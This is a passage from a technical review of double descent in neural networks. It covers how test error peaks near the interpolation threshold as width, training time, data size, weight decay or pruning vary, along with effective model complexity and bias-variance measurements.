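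The training runs were very long. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million steps with batches of 128 images, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The five-layer networks mostly trained for 500,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or about 1,300 epochs, and the Transformers for 80,000 steps of Adam. Only the experiments that tested weight decay used it. The researchers chose these settings because they worked across many experiments without tuning. This makes the networks easy to compare, but someone who tuned the settings to get the best accuracy from a given network might never have seen a peak in test error.

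*Deep double descent* adds label noise of 0% to 20% to its image data. Most of its plots show test error against the correct labels, but the first plot uses noisy test labels, which raises the whole curve. With 15% noise and ten classes, a network with test error $e$ against the correct labels has test error $0.15+0.83e$ against the noisy ones.

Here is what they found when they varied width.

| Data | Network and optimiser | Augmentation | Label noise added | Peak in test error |
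|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, SGD | With and without | 0% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, SGD | With and without | 10%, 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer, Adam | Without | 0% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | With | 0% | No, a plateau |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | With | 5% to 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | With | 0% to 20% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer, SGD | Without | 0% | Yes |
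| Translation, both language pairs | Transformer, Adam | None | 0% | Yes |

The peak in test error was always near the width at which the network could just fit its training data. On clean CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error leveled off around that width and then fell again. Adding label noise turned this plateau into a peak, and more noise made the peak higher, as the linear formulas predict.

More label noise, data augmentation, and more training examples each moved the peak in test error towards larger networks. Each makes the training set harder to fit, so a network needs more capacity to reach zero training error. Increasing the translation training set from 4,000 to 18,000 examples generally lowered the error curve but also shifted it to the right, so for some model sizes the larger data set gave worse translations.

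These shifts are a problem for the rule that Belkin and colleagues used. With 3 by 3 filters, the five-layer network has $378k^2+152k+10$ parameters, which matches the published figure of 1,558,026 at $k=64$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the rule puts the threshold at 500,000 parameters, or $k\approx36$. The rule could account for the shift from augmentation if augmentation is seen as increasing $n$. But label noise moved the peak without changing the number of images or classes. A network can fit correct labels with fewer parameters because images of the same class share features, whereas it has to memorise each wrong label individually.

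Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak informally. At the threshold, there is effectively only one way for the network to fit its training data, so fitting even a few wrong labels ruins the fit everywhere. A larger network has many ways to fit the data, and SGD finds one that fits the wrong labels and still predicts well. To support this explanation, they report that a vote among five networks, each trained with its own draw of the noise, helped most near the threshold. They say the mechanism in deep networks is still an open question.

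### Does the peak need label noise?

Later experiments mostly agree that the peak is hard to see in image classification without added noise. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that test error most often fell steadily as networks grew, because the bias was usually larger than the variance. Adding label noise produced the double-descent curve. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same for MNIST. Without added noise, the test error kept falling past the threshold, at a width of about 15. The curve did bend there, which the paper tentatively attributes to incorrect labels in MNIST itself. With 10% or 20% of the labels corrupted, there was a distinct peak.

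Nakkiran and colleagues argue that double descent isn't fundamentally about noise, and that label noise is a stand-in for model mis-specification. A model family is mis-specified when it can't represent the true relationship. Suppose that a fixed rule, too complicated for any network in the family to learn, decides which labels to change and how. The labels are then not random, and a perfect predictor exists, but the networks would behave exactly as if the changes were random, and the peak in test error would be the same. The linear theory supports this view, since least squares amplifies omitted signal near the interpolation threshold just as it amplifies noise.

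The peaks on clean CIFAR-100 and on translation are their best evidence from deep networks, and I would not lean on either very hard.

Labels can be noisy even when experimenters add no noise. A German sentence has many good English translations, so even a perfect translator could not be sure of the next word. Image collections also contain mislabelled pictures. CIFAR-100 seems harder for these networks than CIFAR-10, which fits the mis-specification view, but there is no independent measure of how badly a ResNet is mis-specified for either data set. Without one, researchers can use the view to explain a peak after it appears but not to predict which clean data sets will produce one.

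### Effective model complexity

Since label noise and training choices both move the peak, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced parameter count with a measure that depends on them. A training procedure $\mathcal T$ takes a set $S$ of $n$ labelled examples and returns a trained model. Its effective model complexity (EMC), for a data distribution $\mathcal D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, is

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{\mathcal D,\varepsilon}(\mathcal T)=\max\big\{n:\ \mathbb E_{S\sim\mathcal D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal T(S))]\le\varepsilon\big\},$$

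the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$. "Procedure" covers everything: architecture, width, optimiser, number of epochs and augmentation.

Their generalised double descent hypothesis concerns what happens when someone changes the procedure in a way that raises its EMC, with $n$ training examples:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than $n$, the change lowers the test error.
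- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than $n$, the change lowers the test error.
- If the EMC is close to $n$, the change may lower or raise the test error.

Widening a network or training it for longer raises its effective model complexity (EMC), changing the weight decay also alters the EMC, and adding data raises the number of training examples, $n$. Any of these changes can make the EMC cross $n$, so the hypothesis explains why test error can peak as width, training time, weight decay or the number of examples changes.

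The hypothesis is loose, as Nakkiran and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They have no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$, which they set to 0.1, and no formal definition of "sufficiently". They also don't fully understand what determines the width of the critical interval around the threshold. In practice, experimenters find the interval by looking at where test error departs from the usual pattern. The hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall within this interval, so a rise near the threshold can't count against it.

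The tolerance of 0.1 is also a poor match for the noise experiments, because it marks different stages of memorisation at different noise levels. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, a network that predicts every correct label and memorises none of the wrong ones has a training error of exactly 10%, so it already counts as fitting its data. But the usual explanation of the peak is that the network can barely memorise the wrong labels, which happens only at a lower training error. With 20% noise, a network that predicts every correct label would have to memorise half the wrong ones to count as fitting.

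The second clause of the hypothesis, read literally, is probably false. Augmentation makes a training set harder to fit, so switching it off raises the EMC. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network could memorise all of its CIFAR-10 training images, so switching off random cropping should have lowered its test error, but the error rose from 10.69% to 14.25%. One could argue that the EMC was not "sufficiently" larger than 50,000, but the definition doesn't specify how much larger is sufficient. The hypothesis works much better as a rule of thumb about width and training time, with everything else held fixed, than as a claim about any change that raises the EMC.

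Nakkiran and colleagues prefer EMC to classical measures of capacity, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity (how well a class of models can fit random labels on average), for two reasons. The classical measures don't depend on the true labels, so they can't locate the peak, which moves with label noise. They also don't depend on the training procedure, so they can't account for the effect of augmentation or longer training. Both points are correct, but the classical measures are meant to guarantee, before anyone looks at test data, that the gap between training and test error is small. EMC provides no such guarantee. It describes where a network stands relative to its training set, and finding it requires training the network.

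### Depth instead of width

All the sweeps so far change width. *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2020) compared adding width with adding depth in ResNets on CIFAR-10, using networks already large enough to interpolate the data. Adding width lowered the test error, while adding layers at a fixed width lowered it at first and then raised it. The same U-shaped curve appeared in convolutional networks of infinite width, which can be computed exactly, so insufficient width does not explain the rise.

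This is hard to reconcile with any claim that more capacity always helps past the threshold. A deeper network should be able to fit more examples, so its EMC should rise with depth and its test error should fall. Very deep networks may become harder to train, which could lower their EMC, but this explanation is less convincing because the infinite-width networks have no comparable training difficulty. It is safer to conclude that double descent experiments support making networks wider but provide little evidence about making them deeper.

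Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, varied both using data from a known function. They generated the data from a small random network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of five units, added noise, and trained networks of six shapes on it. The table gives the mean squared test error, averaged over five data sets.

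| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, 500 examples | Test error, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 5 (the true shape) | 141 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 layers of 10 | 331 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 layers of 10 | 441 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 4 layers of 10 | 551 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 5 layers of 10 | 661 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 layers of 1,000 | 1,023,001 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

With 500 examples, extra depth and extra width both hurt performance, and the network with a million parameters did worst, though the differences between three, four and five layers are within the noise. With 50,000 examples, the shape made no difference, even though the largest network still had twenty times as many parameters as examples. The experiment tested no widths between 10 and 1,000, so it can't show whether test error peaked in between. The results match those of the linear models, where someone who knows the right small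 model should use it, but nobody knows the right small model for photographs.

### Repetitions from 2022 to 2026

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reproduced the double-descent curve, with its peak under label noise, in convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. Around the training images, the fitted function changed most sharply in the network just wide enough to reach zero training error, and it was smoother in larger networks.

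Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, widened a ResNet-18 by factors of up to 32 on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% and 20% label noise, using three random seeds. They too found a peak in test error near the threshold. They also classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, bypassing the final linear layer. The error of this classifier fell steadily with width, but its disagreement with the network's output spiked near the threshold. They conclude that the peak comes from the final linear layer, which fails to use features that are already good. If that is right, the peak arises in the part of the network that most resembles linear regression.

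*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) used modular arithmetic instead of images. In modular arithmetic, sums wrap around like hours on a clock. Some of the training answers were deliberately wrong. Double descent appeared for several activation functions (the fixed non-linear functions inside the units), noise levels and optimisers. With two of the activation functions, however, test accuracy levelled off at some width below 10,000.

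Double descent is less clear on clean data. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 MNIST images, with widths from 2 to 10,000 units. They describe the result as a "partial manifestation" of double descent because test error kept falling as width increased. Ten hidden units or fewer were enough to fit every training set perfectly, so the sweep covered little of the range where a first descent could appear. But a curve that only falls is also what we would expect if larger networks were simply better, so it is weak evidence for the full pattern.

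Their threshold of ten hidden units, or 7,960 parameters, is also far below the 600,000 parameters that Belkin and colleagues' rule predicts for the full MNIST training set. The gap may be partly due to how one defines a fit. Matching all ten target numbers for every image imposes $nK$ equations, whereas classifying an image correctly only requires the right output to be the largest of the ten. Even so, ten units is surprisingly few for 60,000 images.

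Kim and colleagues went back to Belkin's own setting, a network with one hidden layer and 4,000 MNIST images. The second descent ran from about 50 to 1,000 hidden units, in agreement with the 2019 result. Then the test loss rose again. At 5,000 units the network has almost four million parameters, about a hundred times the threshold, so this second rise is exactly where the generalised hypothesis rules one out. They suspected that the widest networks needed more training and retrained the one with 5,000 units. The training loss was zero to three decimal places in every run, but the test loss was not:

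| Epochs | Learning rate | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.001 | 0.523 |
| 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.515 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.497 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.048 |

Training 25 times longer lowered the test loss by only 5%, while raising the learning rate tenfold lowered it by more than 90% and removed the second rise. Too little training is therefore a poor explanation of the second rise. Training for 4,000 epochs at ten times the learning rate would cover roughly the same distance as 40,000 epochs at the original rate if gradient descent followed the same path. It evidently did not, since the test loss was 0.048 with the larger rate and 0.515 with the original. The larger steps led to a different solution that fits the training data equally well and predicts far better. Kim and colleagues found that the network trained with the larger learning rate had learned more useful features in its first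 layer.

They support this reading with another experiment, in which they froze the first layer at random values and trained only the second. With 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units, these networks reached zero training error but had very large test errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment covered sizes at and just past the peak in test error, which for random features and least squares is at $N=n$, or 4,000 here. They also started the second layer from random values instead of zero. In an over-parameterised linear model, part of that random start remains after training and adds to the error.

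Most experiments that vary network size change the width and keep the learning rate fixed, but a rate that suits a network with 500 units may not suit one with 5,000. A rise in test error at large widths may therefore come from the learning rate, and an experimenter can check this only by tuning the rate separately at each width.

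## Experiments that vary training time, data and regularisation

The longer a network trains, the more of its training set it can fit, so one long run can take it past the interpolation threshold without changing its size. Nakkiran and colleagues expected test error to fall, rise and fall again during such a run, and it did for their larger networks.

### Test error during a single run

They trained ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, with the same settings as in their width sweeps. How the test error changed over a run depended on the width:

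- In small networks, which never came close to zero training error, test error fell throughout.
- In medium networks, which only just reached zero training error by the end, test error fell and then rose. For these it was best to stop early.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose to a peak around the time the network fitted its training data, and then fell again.

Nakkiran et al. explain the effect of training time using effective model complexity (EMC), the number of examples a training procedure can fit, which grows with the number of epochs. A small network's EMC never reaches the size of the training set. A medium network's EMC reaches it as training ends, which leaves the network at the peak in test error. A large network's EMC reaches it early, and for the rest of training the network is in the region where extra capacity lowers test error.

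The peak across epochs appeared with Adam, plain SGD and SGD with momentum, under several learning rate schedules, but only with added label noise. Clean CIFAR-100 and translation showed a peak across model sizes but not across epochs. EMC does not explain this difference, because a large network trained on clean CIFAR-100 also crosses the threshold during training.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

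Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, offer an explanation that does not involve the threshold. Consider linear regression with many more examples than features, where feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$ and true coefficient $\beta_i$, and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent from zero with step size $\eta$, the excess error is close to

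$$\sum_i\left[\lambda_i\beta_i^2\,(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\big)^2\right].$$

The first term is the signal in feature $i$ that the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with time. The second is the noise that the model has fitted through that feature, and it grows. Each feature therefore has its own U-shaped curve, and $\eta\lambda_i$ determines how quickly the model moves along it.

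One of their examples has two features with step size 0.05. The first has variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, and the second has variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10. Both carry a signal of 2.25, but the model learns the second about 44 times more slowly. With $\sigma^2/n=2$, noise heavy enough to make the effect easy to see, the formula gives these values.

| Step | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
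|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 78 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| End | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The total falls, rises and falls again, even though this model has only two parameters and is far from interpolating its data. Heckel and Yilmaz conclude that epoch-wise double descent, unlike the model-wise kind, doesn't require over-parameterisation. The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to give the slow feature a larger step size so that both curves reach their minimum at the same step. This reduces the lowest total from 3.06 to 2.12.

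Using a smaller step size for some layers also removed double descent during training in neural networks. In a two-layer network, the output layer learned faster than the first layer, and test error showed double descent even on noiseless data. A smaller step size for the output layer removed the double descent and lowered the error. A theorem for this network is weaker evidence, since it only gives an upper bound on the error and requires the width to grow at least as fast as $n^{10}$. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, a smaller step size removed the second peak when applied to the last layer of a five-layer convolutional network or the later half of a ResNet-18. In the convolutional network, it also improved the best error reached during training.

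The two-feature example doesn't fully match the large ResNets, though. Its error rises again after step 670 because the slow feature eventually absorbs as much noise as the fast one. For the error to stay low at the end of a long run, whatever the network learns late must absorb less noise than what it learned early.

### Noise in what the network learns first

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, build a linear model that shows epochwise double descent. Label noise affects only the directions in which the data vary most, which gradient descent learns first. The directions it learns last are informative and free of label noise. Test error therefore rises while the model fits the noise in the early directions and falls when it learns the later ones.

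Their model has two critical noise levels. Below the lower one, the test error does not rise and then fall again during training. Between the two, it does, and it is lowest at the end of training. Above the higher one, the error still falls a second time but stays above its first minimum, so it is better to stop early.

The experiment used ResNet18s of four widths on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each combination of width and label noise. With clean labels, test error fell throughout training at every width. In the two widest networks, a rise in test error followed by a second fall first appeared at 2.5% label noise. Training to the end gave the lowest test error for noise between 2.5% and 5% at the standard width, and between 2.5% and 7.5% in a network about 1.4 times as wide. At 10% noise, test error in both networks was lower at its first minimum than at the end of training.

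These noise levels don't apply to other set-ups, and 10% is not a general cut-off. Nakkiran and colleagues, who used different networks and training settings, report runs with 10% noise in which the final error was below the first minimum.

Stephenson and Lee removed the peak in two ways. First, they kept only the 100 principal components of the images with the greatest variance, which together hold 90% of the total. The peak vanished, as expected if it depends on small-scale features that the network learns late, but the test error got worse. Second, they trained the network normally and then replaced its last-layer weights with values from an approximate formula for the fully trained weights. The peak vanished at every noise level from 0 to 40%, and the test error was as low as or lower than with standard training.

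Stephenson and Lee call this second procedure a strict counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, because the number of examples it can fit passes the size of the training set without a peak in test error. That claim is too strong, since under the hypothesis test error *may* rise near the threshold but does not have to. Their result does weaken the idea that crossing the threshold causes the rise. Their own account is weakest on noise, because it is not obvious that randomly chosen wrong labels add noise only in the fast directions, and they leave open which noise model suits deep networks.

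Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, also find that the last layer contributes to the errors. They fitted a new linear classifier to the last hidden layer, and it predicted clean labels better than the network did. But while test accuracy was falling, the features in the last hidden layer also got worse on one of their measures, so the last layer is probably not the only cause. When they removed the label noise, the double descent disappeared.

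### Following clean and wrong labels separately

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. They tracked the loss separately for correctly and wrongly labelled images.

All three networks learned the correct labels first. The largest did so within about 100 epochs and then learned the wrong labels, while its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling. The other two trained for a million epochs, ten times longer, but their test loss did not recover. By the end, all three had fitted the wrong labels about equally well, so fitting the noise isn't enough to produce a second descent.

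Kubo and colleagues also compared each layer's average activity for correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same thing, such as frogs. In the deeper layers, the two averages moved apart as the network memorised the wrong labels. They suggest that one small part of the network comes to handle the general pattern while the rest memorises. But the middle network separated the two groups as well as the largest did, and it never recovered.

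They also found a unit in an early layer of the largest network whose activity grew far beyond that of its neighbours at about the time the test loss began to fall. They think this unit compresses the input and so frees capacity for memorising. Their evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time, but similar units also appeared late in the two networks that did not recover.

Class imbalance may have a similar effect to label noise. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained networks to sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. Test loss showed epoch-wise double descent on 7 million events in their natural, unequal proportions, but not on 800,000 events in equal proportions. The study suggests that imbalance changes how fast the network learns individual features. However, the two data sets also differ ninefold in size,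 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance.

Of these explanations, I find different learning speeds the most convincing, because Heckel and Yilmaz removed the peak by changing only the step sizes. Their result also shows that the peak depends partly on how the network is trained.

In epoch-wise double descent, a network predicts new examples well early in training, then gets worse, and later recovers. This differs from grokking, in which a network fits its training data while its test accuracy stays near chance, and only much later predicts new examples well.

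### When more data does not help

Nakkiran and colleagues also held the network and its training procedure fixed and varied the number of examples. For two sizes of Transformer, training on more sentences gave worse translations over part of the range tested. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, four times as many images gave no improvement over a range of widths, though smaller and larger networks did benefit.

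More data lowers test error at most model sizes but also moves the peak to larger models. A Transformer that is well past the threshold with 4,000 training sentences may therefore be at the peak with 18,000.

Both effects can be calculated exactly in linear regression. Nakkiran varied the number of examples $n$ for the minimum-norm fit, with 1,000 independent normal features, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The formula for excess error gives these values.

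| Examples | Missed signal | Amplified noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples makes the error almost six times larger, and worse than always predicting zero, which gives 1.

With $p=1000$ features, a signal of size $\|\beta\|=1$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$, each new training example lets the fit recover another thousandth of the signal. It also adds error from noise, by about $\sigma^2(1+F)/(p-n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $F\approx n/(p-n)$ measures how much the fit already amplifies noise. At 900 examples, $F$ is 9 and the added error is $0.01\times10/100=0.001$, which cancels the gain. After that, each example adds more error than it removes. In general,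 the error starts to rise at $n=p(1-\sigma/\|\beta\|)$, so it rises after fewer examples when the data are noisier, and from the first example when the noise is as large as the signal.

In this setting, bias falls with every new example, and variance alone causes the peak. Nakkiran points out that bias can also rise with more data if the true relationship isn't linear.

### Weight decay and early stopping

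Changing the weight decay should also move a network across the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and weight decay from 0 to 0.1. Test error varied with weight decay much as it did with model size, although some runs were unstable and the plot is noisy. Weight decay prevents the peak only if it is strong enough. In their five-layer convolutional networks, a weight decay of 0.0005 left both the model-wise and the epoch-wise peak in place.

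Early stopping did better. When they took each network at its best epoch, most of the peaks disappeared. This fits the EMC account, because a network that stops early may never reach zero training error. They also saw no setting in which more data hurt with early stopping, and on translation, training on 18,000 sentences was always better than training on 4,000. Test error still peaked as width grew for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, even with the best stopping time, and they don't explain why.

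An engineer can't know in advance which epoch will give the lowest test error. On mildly noisy data, Stephenson and Lee warn that the usual stopping rule finds the first minimum and misses a lower one later. On noisier data, the first minimum may be the lowest, so Nakkiran and colleagues' claim that early stopping helps only in a relatively narrow range of models near the threshold seems too strong.

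### Tuned ridge regression

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that the right amount of regularisation removes the peak in a simple case. They used ridge regression with the penalty $\lambda\|\hat\beta\|^2$. The features are independent standard normals, the labels are linear in them, and the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. The best penalty is then

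$$\lambda=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{\|\beta\|^2},$$

whatever the number of examples, and the expected excess error is

$$\mathbb E\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2+\lambda},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the data matrix, with zeros to make up the number if $n<p$. A new example adds a row to the matrix, and this can never reduce a singular value. Every term in the sum therefore shrinks or stays the same, so more data never hurts on average. Even when a singular value is close to zero, $\lambda$ keeps the denominator away from zero, so the error has no peak.

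In the example with 1,000 features, the best penalty is 10. It lowers the excess error from 1.11 to about 0.10 at 990 examples, and from 0.19 to about 0.15 at 900. It makes almost no difference at 500 or 2,000 examples. They also proved that more data never hurts with any fixed penalty above the best one. A penalty that is too high gives a larger error than necessary, but no peak.

A third theorem covers model size, for a model trained on a random projection of high-dimensional inputs onto $d$ dimensions. With the best penalty for each $d$, test error on average never rises as $d$ grows. The best penalty changes with $d$ because the signal lost in the projection acts as noise.

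"Never worse" can be a weak guarantee. In the weak-feature example from the section on linear models, the best ridge penalty only lowers the full model's excess error from 0.63 to about 0.62, while a model with the 14 most useful features has an excess error of 0.08. Tuning the penalty removes the peak, but it can't make up for not knowing which features matter.

Even with the best penalty for each sample size, ridge regression can get worse with more data when the noise depends on the input. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues show this with a two-feature example. With probability 0.98, an example has only the first feature and the label 1. Otherwise, it has only the second feature and a label of 20 or −20 at random. The expected error is below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. The noisy feature needs a large penalty and the clean one a small penalty, but ridge regression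 applies the same penalty to both. The rise is tiny, but it rules out a general theorem that more data never hurts when the penalty is tuned. For normal features with unequal variances, they conjecture that more data never hurts and support this with numerical checks.

Their experiments went beyond the theorems:

- With 30 features of unequal variance, the unregularised fit had two peaks as the number of examples grew, and tuned ridge had none.
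- With random features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, tuned ridge removed the peak both when they varied the number of examples and when they varied the number of features.
- For five-layer convolutional networks on clean CIFAR-100, they chose a setting known to peak and trained each width with several values of weight decay. With the best value for each width, test error was "largely monotonic". No single value was best for every width.

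The last result is the most relevant to deep networks. It also shows that using the same weight decay for all widths can create a peak in test error that tuning it for each width would have removed.

### Pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network by permanently setting some of its weights to zero. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network from near its original starting weights. They mostly used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted.

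Light pruning changed little. With more pruning, the network could only just fit its training data, and test accuracy fell. With still more, often above 90%, the network could no longer memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose. Beyond that, the network lost useful information and accuracy collapsed. Removing weights at random produced the same pattern. Pruning an over-parameterised network thus moves it back along the model-wise curve, from larger models towards smaller ones, so pruning a little to reduce overfitting may make it worse.

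He and colleagues found no clear pattern of this kind without added label noise. With noise, accuracy at the best epoch mostly rose as they pruned, dipping only slightly where last-epoch accuracy dropped. So early stopping largely removes this peak in test error too.

The experiments suggest that networks predict worse when training moves their weights further from their starting values. On MNIST, this distance peaked where test accuracy was lowest, but on CIFAR-100 it had no distinct peak, so distance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

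### What a practitioner can infer

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical relevance of double descent, because early stopping and similar regularisation usually remove it. This is mostly right for an engineer who tunes weight decay for each model size and picks the stopping time on held-out data. They can expect a wider network or a larger training set to help or make little difference, and can choose the width largely by cost. The evidence for this comes from experiments with image classifiers and translation models, and from theorems about linear models. It is still worth checking, because early stopping alone did not remove the peak in test error on CIFAR-100 without label noise.

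Without tuning, training error is the main thing to check. If it only just reaches zero by the end of the run and the labels are noisy, a slightly wider network, a longer run or more data could each make test error worse. If doubling the data gives a disappointing result in that case, more data might still help a much wider network, or one trained with stronger weight decay. If test error starts to rise during a run, continuing at least one run well past that point and saving the weights along the way can be useful, because test error sometimes falls again to a lower minimum.

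## Measurements inside trained networks

Several groups have retrained networks many times at each width, or measured their decision boundaries, sensitivity and curvature, to find out what changes where test error peaks. Many quantities peak there too, so correlates of double descent are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that any of them causes it.

### Retraining to measure bias and variance

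Estimating the variance at a given width takes more than one network. For every width, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, made 50 new training sets by sampling from the original one with replacement, and trained a network on each. The scatter of the 50 outputs around their mean estimates the variance, and the squared distance from that mean to the true label estimates the bias. The bias estimate includes any noise in the test labels.

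The networks had one hidden layer and trained long after they had fitted every example. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, bias and variance both fell as width grew. With only 100 MNIST images, both still fell when the researchers tuned the step size for each width, but with one step size for all widths, bias no longer fell steadily.

They also split the variance by source. Let $S$ be the training set and $O$ the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. Then

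$$\operatorname{Var}(h)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_S\big[\operatorname{Var}_O(h\mid S)\big]}_{\text{random choices in training}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_S\big(\mathbb E_O[h\mid S]\big)}_{\text{choice of data}}.$$

The variance estimates used 10 training sets with 10 random starts each. In over-parameterised networks, variance from the random start shrank as width grew, while variance from the choice of training set rose slowly and levelled off. Total variance fell because wider networks trained on the same data differed less from one another.

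Two years later Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that variance rises and then falls as a network gets wider. They varied the width of a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, split the 50,000 training images into two halves and trained one network on each. If the two networks output $f_1$ and $f_2$ for a test image, then $\tfrac12\|f_1-f_2\|^2$ is an unbiased estimate of the variance at that image. Subtracting it from the total squared error leaves the bias. They repeated this for three random splits. Bias fell steadily with width, and both patterns also appeared with other architectures, data sets and loss functions.

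Yang and colleagues say that the hump is also visible in the plots of Neal and colleagues, who did not mention it. The two methods also differ in how much their training samples overlap. Two samples drawn with replacement share about 63% of their distinct images, which makes the networks trained on them more alike, while the two halves share none. With halves, however, each network trains on only 25,000 images, and a smaller training set moves the interpolation threshold to a smaller width.

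Total error is the sum of the bias and variance curves, so its shape depends on their relative size. If variance dominates everywhere, the error rises and then falls, as it did with cross-entropy loss. Double descent requires bias to dominate in small networks and variance to dominate near the hump. Label noise produced this pattern by raising the variance. If bias is much larger throughout, the error only falls. This explains most of Yang and colleagues' results on clean data, and may explain those of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, who did not measure variance.

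A hump in the variance can have causes other than the interpolation threshold. Yang and colleagues analysed a linear network with $d$ inputs, $p$ hidden units, and random first-layer weights, trained on far more examples than either $d$ or $p$. With a negligible ridge penalty, the network learns only the part of the signal that lies in its $p$ random directions, which is a share $\gamma=p/d$ on average over the random weights. The squared bias is then $(1-\gamma)^2$ and the total error is $1-\gamma$, so the variance is $\gamma(1-\gamma)$.

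| Hidden units per input, $\gamma$ | Squared bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance peaks at $p=d/2$, even though the labels are clean and the model is far from interpolating its data. The hump in a ResNet could therefore come partly from this effect and partly from the noise amplification seen in linear regression at $p=n$, and the measurements do not separate the two. Yang and colleagues call the fall in variance the main unexplained mystery and conjecture that regularisation causes it.

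They also compared ResNets of different depths and found that deeper ones had lower bias, slightly higher variance (by about 0.01), and usually lower total error. They expect the added variance to eventually outweigh the reduction in bias, which would fit the U-shaped curve that another group found when it added layers to networks already able to interpolate.

These studies mainly show how test error divides into bias and variance. If bias falls steadily while total error peaks, the peak must lie in the variance. This rules out explanations in which networks near the threshold are wrong in the same way every time, but it doesn't explain why their predictions vary.

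### Averaging several networks

Averaging the outputs of $K$ independently trained networks does not change the bias and divides the variance by $K$. Averaging five networks therefore lowers the squared error by four fifths of the variance, so the reduction is largest where the variance is largest.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran a version of this test. At each width, they trained five ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, each with separately drawn 15% label noise, and took the networks' most common answer. This vote improved results most around the interpolation threshold. They ran the same comparison for five-layer convolutional networks without label noise.

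The logic of the squared-error formula also applies to voting, though the formula does not hold exactly. With two classes and five networks that make independent errors, a majority vote is right 84% of the time on an image that each network gets right 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time on one that each gets right 40% of the time. A large gain from voting means that the networks are mostly right and err on different images.

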